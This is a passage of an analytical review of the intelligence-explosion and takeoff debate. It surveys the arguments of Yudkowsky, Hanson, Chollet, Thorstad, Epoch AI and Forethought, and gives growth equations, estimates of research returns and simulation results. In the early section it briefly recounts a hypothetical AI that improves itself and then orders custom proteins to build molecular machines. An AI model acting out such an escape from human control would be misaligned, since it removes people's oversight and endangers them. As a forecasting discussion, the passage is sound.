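He discusses a gap in this argument. Selection for intelligence probably became stronger as our ancestors relied more on their brains, so brain evolution could have kept a steady pace even as returns fell. He replies that a mutation with a small advantage usually dies out. One that raises fitness by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading through the population, so brain evolution would have nearly stopped if the benefit of each mutation had fallen very far. But fitness isn't the same as intelligence, and he grants that being slightly cleverer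 than one's rivals might have brought outsized rewards, for example in attracting mates.

Cunningham and colleagues found that benchmark scores rise almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so each equal gain requires multiplying computing power by the same factor. That looks a lot like the first step towards a fizzle. It doesn't settle the matter, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed, and a small gain in score might be a large gain in research ability. Chalmers similarly notes that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Even so, benchmark scores are more direct evidence about machines than fossils are, so it would be odd to give the fossils more weight.

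In a scenario that Yudkowsky offered only as an example, an AI improves its own software until it is clever enough to predict the structure of proteins, then orders custom proteins from laboratories and uses them to build molecular machines. He associated protein structure prediction with the late stages of an explosion, but by 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised system, was predicting many structures accurately, and no explosion had come first.

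### Hanson's side of the 2008 debate

The economist Robin Hanson debated this view with Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts in 2008, later collected in a book. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which claims its tools are so good at improving one another that it will soon outgrow the rest of the economy. Investors would be sceptical of that claim, and he thought they should be equally sceptical of a similar claim about a self-improving AI. His historical example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who hoped to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Engelbart's ideas were very influential, but his team didn't outgrow the rest of the economy.

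Hanson expected growth to become much faster, as it had on four earlier occasions he identified: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Yudkowsky quotes him as saying that, if the pattern held, the next transition would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double in a week to a month. Hanson expected the cause to be software copies of human brains, which would let people turn computers into skilled workers.

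Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about whether one project could do this alone. Hanson expected AI systems to improve mainly by buying, selling and copying one another's innovations, as firms do now. He thought a project that kept its discoveries to itself would lose the benefit of everyone else's. Yudkowsky expected the returns to self-improvement to be so high that a lead of a few days could become decisive.

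They also disagreed about method. Hanson distrusted new theories about distant events and preferred patterns that had worked on familiar cases. Yudkowsky replied that a pattern can break when its causes change. Chip speeds rose at a steady rate while human engineers designed them, but that rate should change if the designers run on the chips and think faster every year. He added that people who rely on historical patterns choose different ones and get different answers.

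Events have so far been closer to Hanson's expectations on this point. Several companies compete with broadly similar methods, and no single system has gained a large lead over the rest of the world. Yudkowsky had already moved slightly toward Hanson's view by 2013, after seeing how much chess programs improved when their developers shared code. He would reply that none of this tests his claim yet, because the returns to self-improvement haven't become high enough for a small lead to grow. AI companies also keep much of their research secret, one of the conditions he gave for a single project to get far ahead.

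### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021

In November 2021, MIRI published an exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano about whether weaker systems would transform the world before human-level ones arrived. Christiano defended the gradual view from his 2018 essay. Yudkowsky replied that technologies sometimes do very little until the last necessary piece is in place, and that human intelligence looked like such a case.

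He also doubted that the economy would give much warning. He thought regulation and slow institutions would keep AI out of industries such as housing and medicine, so world output might look normal until AI was powerful enough to act without anyone's permission. The survey in which nine in ten executives reported no recent effect from AI on productivity or employment is consistent with this prediction, but it is equally consistent with AI not yet being very useful to most firms.

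Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view made few testable near-term predictions. They did find one test, whether an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky put it at at least 16%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores. If you had trusted the two equally beforehand, you should now trust Yudkowsky about twice as much on this kind of question. The result is weak evidence about takeoff, because rapid progress in mathematics could come in many small steps.

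Defenders of a sudden takeoff can accept that models have improved through many generations. In Yudkowsky's reactor, adding uranium raised k a little at a time, but the reaction went from dying out to growing once k passed 1. After 100 rounds, an initial burst of neutrons shrinks to 13% of its size if k is 0.98 and grows sevenfold if k is 1.02. A small improvement in AI research ability could make a similar difference, even if every benchmark had risen smoothly up to that point.

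But a reactor also multiplies neutrons before it reaches the threshold. When k is 0.5, each neutron from outside leads to two in total, counting itself, and when k is 0.9 it leads to ten. If AI's ability to improve itself rises gradually, human research should likewise become several times more productive before AI can keep improving without it. A takeoff that starts at human level with little acceleration beforehand requires AI research ability to jump most of the way to the threshold within one or two generations of AI systems.

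## The view that it comes long after human-level AI, slowly, or not at all

Some sceptics think human-level AI could arrive without setting off an intelligence explosion. Others expect AI to speed up progress, but only gradually and across the whole economy. A few think no explosion is possible. Sceptics often defend these claims together, but evidence against one may not be evidence against the others.

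Academics seem to be more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at leading AI companies. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found this difference in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, for which they interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They had invited 182 people, so researchers who dismiss the whole subject may have declined. The difference is also hard to interpret, because company staff may be better informed from seeing unreleased models, but people who expect dramatic progress are also more likely to join those companies.

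### Chollet on environment and culture

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, published an essay in 2017 called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The argument he quotes goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence is always skill at particular problems in a particular environment. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days.
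2. Much of what makes people capable is outside their brains, in language, books, tools and other people. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago never learned to read.
3. A better brain therefore achieves little unless its surroundings improve too. People with exceptionally high IQs don't have correspondingly exceptional power over the world.
4. No individual could build a human-level AI. Civilisation as a whole does it, over a long time.
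5. So an AI couldn't build something greater than itself either, even if it were more intelligent than any person.

Chollet supports the first step with the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that most of those possible problems have no pattern, whereas the real world has many. He illustrates this with a coin that may be biased. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance suits only one kind of coin. A more general rule, which can learn the bias of any coin, estimates the chance of heads by adding one to the number of heads so far and dividing by the number of flips plus two. After four heads in a row it gives heads a 5/6 chance, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about 2/3. A person is more general still, and would notice if heads and tails were alternating.

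Chollet also based his argument on the AI of his day, which he described as "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks" such as playing Go or classifying images. That evidence is out of date, because a single language model can now write software, solve olympiad problems and draft contracts.

The argument about culture is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go in three days by playing against itself. People had built up their knowledge of Go over generations, but the program surpassed them without studying their games. However, Go has fixed rules and every game ends with a clear result, so the example applies well only to the parts of AI research that a computer can score.

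The weakest step is the last, because it compares a single AI with a whole civilisation. One more human-level researcher would add little, but Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of millions. These AIs would have learned from much of what civilisation has written. If it takes a civilisation to build AI, millions of such workers look more like a civilisation than a single genius does.

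Chollet could still say that a shortage of something else would hold the workers back, since he thinks human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. In the reply that MIRI published, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster and can use computers but can't run new physical experiments. He guesses that progress might speed up only 50 times, which would still fit more than four years of research into a month.

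### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad is willing to assume that AI will come close to human intelligence, but he argues against the "singularity hypothesis" that its general intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. A thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years at 2% growth a year, 20 years if intelligence doubled every two years, and less than 18 months in one of Bostrom's models.

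Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and so needs extraordinary evidence. This is fair, but the claim looks less extraordinary when compared with the four earlier occasions Hanson counted when growth became much faster.

The second is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. He argues that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so AI researchers would face it too. But he grants that this difficulty may not matter much for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". His argument therefore doesn't rule out an explosion that makes five years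 of progress in six months and then slows down.

The third reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. With most past technologies, people were part of what couldn't go faster. A word processor saves typing, but someone still has to think of what to write. Full automation of AI research would remove the human bottleneck, though companies would still have to wait for experiments and new chips. Even a tenfold speed-up would compress two and a half years of progress into three months.

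The fourth is physics. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together makes circuits hard to power and cool. This limits chips, but a software intelligence explosion wouldn't need better ones. Thorstad adds that algorithms may also be nearing the best possible performance. AI algorithms show little sign of this so far. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett estimate that AI software has recently been improving three- to fourfold each year.

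Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear improvement. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that has grown exponentially.

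They now have one in METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, which has recently been doubling about every four months. But Thorstad's underlying point still has force, because spending on chips also grew very quickly over the same period, and a model that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as good at designing AI.

Thorstad also disputes Chalmers's argument for the proportionality thesis, which holds that design ability keeps pace with intelligence. Chalmers compared Turing with an average person and suggested that a fairly small difference between them was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some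 of Turing's contemporaries may have been cleverer than Turing and still unable to design a computer.

Bostrom's fastest model assumes that AI gets easier to improve as it becomes more capable. To support this, he supposes that capacity has doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But Thorstad points out that the research effort needed to keep chips improving at the same rate rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

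This is a serious problem for Bostrom's model, but it doesn't show that self-improvement would stall. Effort rose eighteenfold, while chips improved by vastly more than that. If AI researchers multiplied as quickly as the chips improved, they could more than make up for the growing difficulty. Thorstad argues only that defenders of an explosion haven't given good enough reasons to expect one, not that it is physically impossible.

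### Broad automation instead of automated research

Erdil, Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu expect AI to transform the economy, but mainly by doing ordinary work. Besiroglu told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that talking about an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution "a horsepower explosion". Physical power did increase enormously, but much else changed too. Erdil and Besiroglu have a commercial interest in this view because they co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

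Erdil and Barnett start their case with the history of economic growth. They report that output per worker in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and they attribute about 0.4 percentage points of this to public and private research and development. About half of the growth came from capital deepening, which means giving each worker more machines, buildings and other equipment. Much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

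Suppose that 1% more equipment raises output by 0.4%, and 1% more labour raises it by 0.6%. Doubling the equipment alone raises output by about 32%, because there are too few people to make good use of it. But if AI can replace workers in general, a company can buy AI workers as it buys machines, so it can double both and double its output. The extra output then pays for more machines and AI workers. Epoch AI expects a larger economy to become more productive as well, partly through learning by doing, so growth would accelerate to perhaps ten times today's rate or more.

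In these forecasts, progress towards human-level AI is slow, but the growth that follows is fast. Erdil and Besiroglu don't expect human-level AI before 2045. Once growth takes off, according to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, they expect the economy to double every year or two, which means growth of 41–100% a year. Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) gives a median of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated. Barnett expects a transformed economy in 10 to 15 years, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, which was written without listening to the recording.

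The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects a more gradual change. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* describes him as expecting human-level AI to blend into economic growth of about 2% a year. The reviewer objects that this partly amounts to denying that the AI would be human-level. If AI could do nearly all cognitive work cheaply, it would be odd for the economy to grow no faster than before.

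Erdil and Barnett also think AI will take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully replace researchers. They looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do, such as preparing tissue samples, and judged that only six could be done with abstract reasoning alone. But this is much better evidence about medicine than about AI research, where the experiments run on computers. For AI research, their argument depends on researchers needing other skills, such as managing long projects and working with a team.

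*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons to expect AI research to go early:

- AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them is worthwhile even if the first AI workers are expensive to run.
- A much cleverer researcher can be vastly more productive than an average colleague, whereas in many other jobs extra intelligence makes less difference.
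- Research can tolerate many failed ideas if a few are excellent. Surgery can't.
- Few rules require a human to do AI research.

So far, events have favoured the reply. By August 2026 AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with little supervision, while most executives surveyed had seen no effect on their own firms. But AI companies adopt their own products first, and other firms may be slow to adopt AI even when it can do the work. Erdil and Barnett's prediction was about AI taking over research completely, which hadn't happened anywhere.

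Their figures for economic growth may also matter less than they seem. Research can add little to growth when the number of researchers changes slowly, but a great deal if that number rises a thousandfold. Most of AI's economic value could come from ordinary work even if automated research causes AI's rapid improvement. The reply adds that governments may care more about chips, cyber operations and weapons than about total output, and so put AI research first.

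The disagreement is therefore about whether AI research can speed itself up without a growing supply of chips. Erdil and Barnett think this would be about as likely as not if research needed only thinking, but they consider it unlikely because research also needs experiments, which use computing power.

People who reject a software intelligence explosion may still expect AI to reach human level. In a LessWrong discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, one of them wrote that AI would eventually match or exceed people in virtually every domain.

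### Can self-improvement explode at all?

Chollet makes the strongest claim, that a self-improving system can't sustain exponential progress in the real world. He argues that such systems are already common. Factory robots help make better factory robots, and investors reinvest their profits. When one part of a system improves, he says, another becomes the bottleneck, so the whole improves at a steady pace or levels off. In *François Chollet*, an AI Podcast Clips excerpt from an interview with Lex Fridman, he accepts that self-improvement is real and can speed up problem-solving, but says it typically doesn't lead to an explosion.

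His main example is science. He thinks physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as it had in the previous fifty years, and that mathematics isn't moving much faster than it did in 1920. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science, but mostly blames human institutions. He adds that AI systems, unlike people, can copy what they know.

Yudkowsky also points out that the world economy has grown exponentially, which contradicts Chollet's general rule. But exponential growth can mean growth by the same percentage every year, and an intelligence explosion requires the percentage to rise. The economy is evidence that self-improving systems can avoid linear growth for a long time, but not that AI progress will speed up.

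Nothing physical grows without limit, so any explosion must eventually slow down. Thorstad gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A model published in 1960 projected that it would reach infinity by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and forecasters came to expect a peak of about 11 billion, but the growth before the slowdown still changed the world. An intelligence explosion could likewise stop well short of infinity and still leave AI far ahead of people.

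### LeCun and the limits of language models

Yann LeCun, who helped invent the neural networks behind modern image recognition, said in a May 2025 interview quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* that simply scaling up large language models would never produce human-level AI. He later left Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. Brown University (2026) quotes him as saying that the industry has invested hundreds of billions of dollars in the expectation that language models will reach human level, and that this is "complete BS".

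LeCun thinks AI needs a world model, which predicts how an action will change the world. A robot with a good one could predict that pulling a tablecloth will break the plates, and do something else. Language models learn mostly from text, whereas he wants systems to learn from video, sound and scientific measurements. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that at a conference that year he granted that language models can write code and pass the bar exam, but called them essentially useless for data such as video from industrial sensors. He pointed to the lack of household robots and fully self-driving cars.

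Chollet made a similar case in August 2024. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* summarises his view that language models had seemed to overcome some of their weaknesses only because of superficial, brittle fixes. That view has held up poorly, at least in mathematics. Less than a year later, models reached gold-medal scores on new olympiad problems, which fixes for familiar questions can't easily explain.

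LeCun's prediction still stands, because no language model matches people at nearly all cognitive work. It is also hard to test, because developers now train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, as well as making them larger and feeding them more text. If a descendant of today's models reached human level, LeCun could reasonably say that something other than scaling was responsible.

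If LeCun is right, an explosion that starts at human level would have to wait until somebody finds a better method, which could take two years or forty. But one that starts below human level might not have to wait, because AI research consists largely of reading, reasoning and writing code. A model that can't interpret video from a factory camera might still be able to improve a training algorithm, or even discover the kind of world model LeCun wants. His argument would rule this out only if research judgement depends on the abilities that language models lack.

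A long wait could also make the eventual takeoff faster. If companies keep building data centres for language models in the meantime, they will create the kind of hardware overhang that Muehlhauser and Bostrom described.

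## Whether better AI research outruns diminishing returns

Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find. People who expect an intelligence explosion would generally agree, but they think the AI workforce could grow faster than the difficulty does. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If the next doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last one, it will take less time.

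Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four copies need four and a half months, and progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two copies finish in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up even though ideas are still getting harder to find.

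### Jones's equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for how research produces new ideas. Applied to AI software, it becomes

increase in A per month = k × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

- A is the efficiency of the software. It doubles when the same chips can do twice as much work.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate work or have to wait for each other.
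- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same researchers keep improving the software by the same percentage every month. If β is above 0, the percentage falls as the software improves.
- k is a constant that sets the overall pace.

After full automation, AI does the research. With a fixed stock of chips, the amount of AI labour is proportional to A, so A can replace L in the equation:

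increase in A per month = constant × A^(1 + λ − β)

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β. This is Cunningham and colleagues' condition, with 1 − β in place of a and λ in place of b × c.

Most researchers express the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, software efficiency doubles r times. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Ord instead uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both are above 1 when λ is greater than β, but their values usually differ. If λ is 1 and β is 2/3, the ratio is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is about 1.33.

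Suppose the first doubling takes six months in each of these cases:

| Who does the research | λ | β | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, with r = 1.5 | 1 | 2/3 | 6 months | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3 |
| AI, with r = 0.75 | 1 | 4/3 | 6 months | 7.6 | 9.5 | 12 |
| A fixed number of people | 1 | 2/3 | 6 months | 9.5 | 15 | 24 |

Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in the top and bottom rows. The only difference is that the AI workforce grows and the human one doesn't.

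In the top row, software becomes a thousand times more efficient after 26 months and a million times more efficient less than three months later. Infinitely many doublings would take about 29 months, so efficiency would become infinite then. Infinite efficiency is physically impossible, but Ord argues that the equation could still be a good model if it fits much of the growth before that point.

He also points out that the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not intelligence, because A measures how many copies the chips can run. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI cleverer. Forethought tries to include such gains by counting an improvement in ability as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as doubling the number of copies would. This makes A more relevant but much harder to measure.

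### How researchers estimate r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research behind it. For example, Thorstad cites an eighteenfold rise in chip research between 1971 and 2014, which is a little over four doublings. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times in that period, so r is roughly 5. Forethought cites similar estimates, about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips, though it thinks they may be somewhat high. So ideas can become much harder to find while r stays far above 1. Chips were designed by people, whose number grew slowly, so progress in chips didn't set off an explosion.

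In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) recommend this method only for rough estimates. It works best when research effort and efficiency have both grown at steady rates for a long time. For better estimates, they add random variation to Jones's equation and find the values of λ and β that best fit the technology's history. When there is little data, they start with a range of plausible values and use the data to narrow it.

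It is often unclear what to measure as research effort. Erdil and colleagues discuss the chess program Stockfish. The research effort behind it could be the work of people who develop leading chess programs, or of everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the smaller group usually grows faster because it starts from almost nothing. Suppose the program's efficiency grows by 40% a year, the smaller group by 50% and the larger group by 20%. Dividing efficiency growth by the group's growth gives an r of 0.8 for the smaller group and 2 for the larger one.

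Some of the effort also comes from other fields. Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020, when its developers added neural networks, a technique developed mostly by people outside computer chess. Researchers also had more computing power for experiments every year, and an estimate that ignores this overstates their contribution to progress.

These problems often leave the data too weak to show how much research effort matters. Erdil and colleagues report that in many cases no measure of research effort explained a technology's progress significantly better than assuming that effort made no difference, even though research obviously does make a difference.

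### The estimates

Forethought collected central estimates of r from Epoch AI for several kinds of software:

| Software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for optimising plans) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Game-playing AI that learns by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |

Forethought gives the most weight to image recognition, which is closest to today's leading AI systems. Even there, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4.

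Ho and Whitfill's later paper, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for image recognition, language models and AI that learns by trial and error. Chan and colleagues report the 90% ranges as 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last is entirely above 1.

Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field, which leaves out contributions from neighbouring fields. Their estimate of r is too high if the uncounted work grew faster than the counted work, and too low if it grew more slowly. They conclude that the data and assumptions behind the debate are weaker than most people realise, and that experiments would be the best way to improve the evidence.

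These estimates also measure how much computing power it takes to train a model, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on how much it takes to run each copy. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows whether r is similar for training and running models. The true r could also be higher than estimated, because the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools. They also count a gain in ability as a number of extra copies, but it could be worth more than that if no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one.

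Forethought tried to allow for some of this. It thought r might be between 1 and 4 under recent conditions, because new abilities and improvements made after training could each double the measured value. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a software intelligence explosion, in which researchers would no longer get more chips every year.

Progress could still be fast at first if r is below 1. Forethought gives an example in which r is 0.7 and software is doubling once a month when AI takes over all the research. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times more efficient in a little under a year. Forethought very roughly estimates that AI capacity has recently been improving at a similar yearly rate, but that includes the effect of more and better chips. Whether r is above 1 determines how long fast progress can last, but progress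 in the first year depends more on the starting pace.

### From r to a tenfold faster pace

Chan and colleagues calculated how quickly progress would speed up if Ho and Whitfill's estimates were right:

1. The averages across the three fields are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which makes r about 1.4.
2. The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of software efficiency raises the growth rate by about 31%. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before.
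3. It takes about 8.5 doublings for the growth rate to rise tenfold.
4. Better software currently halves the computing power needed to train a given model about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, nine doublings take about 17 months.

After that, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The calculation assumes that AI has fully automated AI research, that r doesn't fall, and that neither computing power nor data limits that research. It also assumes that an AI trained with twice as much effective compute does the work of twice as many researchers, which Chan and colleagues admit is questionable.

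A λ of 1.40 is surprising because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. In Jones's equation λ is normally 1 or less, so doubling the researchers at most doubles the speed. Erdil and colleagues also cite a review of earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research effort. If λ is instead 0.6, the value Forethought uses, and r stays the same, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about three years instead of 17 months. So two people who agree about r can still disagree about the speed of an explosion by a factor of two.

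The 17-month estimate could also be too long. Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, but replacing thousands of human researchers with the equivalent of millions would probably speed up progress immediately.

Nobody has tested these equations on anything like an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues note that economists have checked them against growth of a few percent a year. Cunningham and colleagues write that researchers still need to measure the returns to research when growth isn't steady. A field that has doubled its workforce every ten years provides little evidence about what would happen if its workforce grew a thousandfold in one year.

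### Forethought's simulation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) used a similar equation but added an initial jump in speed and a limit on how good software can get. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden begin their simulation when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times as fast. The company gets no more chips after that. They ran the simulation many times, with values drawn from these ranges:

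| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

A less important input reflects the diminishing returns to having more researchers work at once. Davidson and Houlden also assume that r falls steadily as software improves, and reaches zero when software can improve no further.

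They measure overall AI progress in years at the recent pace, and assume that half of that progress came from software and half from more computing power. Software alone therefore has to make six years' worth of software progress at that pace to equal three years of overall progress.

| Overall progress | Chance of compressing it into a year | Chance of compressing it into four months |
|---|---|---|
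| 3 years or more | About 60% | About 40% |
| 10 years or more | About 20% | About 10% |

The first version of ChatGPT came out three years after GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text. A similar advance starting from AI as good as the best human researchers would probably produce systems well beyond people in many fields. Forethought thinks 30 years of progress in one year would require a fundamentally new kind of AI or far more room for improvement than it expects. It gives about a 20% chance that the explosion would be faster than the median forecast in *AI 2027*.

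Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that guesswork strongly influences the results. They started with Epoch AI's estimate of r for image recognition and then made a series of adjustments:

| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers can improve models after the main training run | 4 |
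| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get easy gains from larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Software gets closer to its limits before full automation | 1.2 |

The first adjustment doubles r. Davidson and Houlden chose a multiplier of 2 because small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. With everything else unchanged, using 1.7 would have lowered their final estimate from 1.2 to 1.0, the threshold between speeding up and slowing down, while using 2.5 would have raised it to about 1.5. They then set the range from one third of 1.2 to three times 1.2. About 58% of the resulting distribution is above 1, so their finding that progress would probably accelerate after the initial jump follows directly from the range they chose.

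Davidson and Houlden have slightly better evidence for the initial speed-up. Five AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be with a workforce like the one in the simulation. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times and averaged 5, which implies a 10-fold speed-up for software alone. When they considered each source of the speed-up separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied 28 times. A simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a central estimate of 8 to be cautious, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

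They are least certain about the limits to improvement. They guess that training the first fully automated researchers will take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses to learn over a lifetime, so there is room for four tenfold improvements before training matches the brain. They think another four to ten might be possible beyond that, because people live too briefly to learn all they could and spend much of their time learning things irrelevant to AI research. Better teaching material alone might give a 3- to 300-fold gain. The largest past gain they cite is a hundredfold over three years, or two tenfold improvements. The limits are one of the clearest points of disagreement with Erdil and Barnett, whom Forethought describes as sceptical that a software explosion would last for more than one tenfold improvement.

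The roughly 60% chance of making three years of progress in one depends more on the jump in speed when AI takes over the research than on r. At the middle settings, each doubling of software initially makes the next only about 3 to 4% faster, and progress starts to slow after a few tenfold improvements. But a year at eight times the recent pace of software progress would produce eight years of software progress, or four years of overall progress, without any further acceleration. A sceptic who thinks r is 0.9 could therefore accept most of the result, but one who thinks the jump would only double the speed could not. The chance of making ten years of progress in one depends much more on r and the distance to the limits, because progress has to keep accelerating for longer.

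Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which AI gradually speeds up research before taking it over completely. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from about 20% to about 30%. Because this simulation began earlier, they had also used a higher r and more room for improvement, and they think these two changes explain the increase. In another version, allowing for the time it takes to train new models barely changed the results.

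The simulation helps show which assumptions matter, but its percentages are hardly independent evidence. Davidson and Houlden call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation, warn of "garbage in, garbage out", and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

### When AI improves chips as well

All these calculations leave out the loops through chip design and chip production, which would also enlarge the AI workforce.

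Suppose each doubling of research effort doubles software efficiency 0.7 times and chip performance 0.5 times. Neither gain alone would make progress accelerate. But the size of the AI workforce depends on the two multiplied together, so it doubles 1.2 times whenever research effort doubles. Progress therefore speeds up, at least once companies have had time to install the better chips.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These estimates are judgements based on qualitative arguments. They are higher for slower loops, and chip production, which has the highest estimate, takes years to complete a cycle.

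*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general model, in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. Better software helps chip designers, for example, and better chips help software researchers. A larger economy can also pay for more research, which makes the economy larger still. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these effects together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. The economist Anton Korinek, a co-author, discusses the model in the podcast episode *Will AI transform economic growth?*. According to the episode's summary, he believes the threshold is closer than most economists' models suggest.

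In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues assumed full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere. Growth reached infinity within six years, which again can't literally happen. They use "explosive" to mean only that the growth rate keeps rising. The 5% figure is small because the simulation already fully automates software research, so the result doesn't show that modest automation across the economy would be enough for explosive growth.

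Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks from hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. It is hard to know how fast that is in practice because, as Chan and colleagues point out, there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

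## Whether compute, data and training time limit the speed

Jones's equation leaves out the chips that run experiments, the data models learn from and the months a training run takes. Any of these could slow progress, even with millions of AI researchers.

AI research uses chips to train new models, run experiments and run the AIs that do the research. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers only the last use, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips for training and experiments would prevent an explosion.

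### Ten times the researchers on the same chips

Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a month. AI then gives it the equivalent of 1,000 researchers, but no more chips. If labour and chips are good substitutes, the extra researchers can make up for the lack of extra chips by choosing experiments more carefully, testing ideas on much smaller models and catching bugs before a run starts. If labour and chips are complements, most of the new researchers will be waiting for chips, because nobody can trust an idea until a large experiment has tested it.

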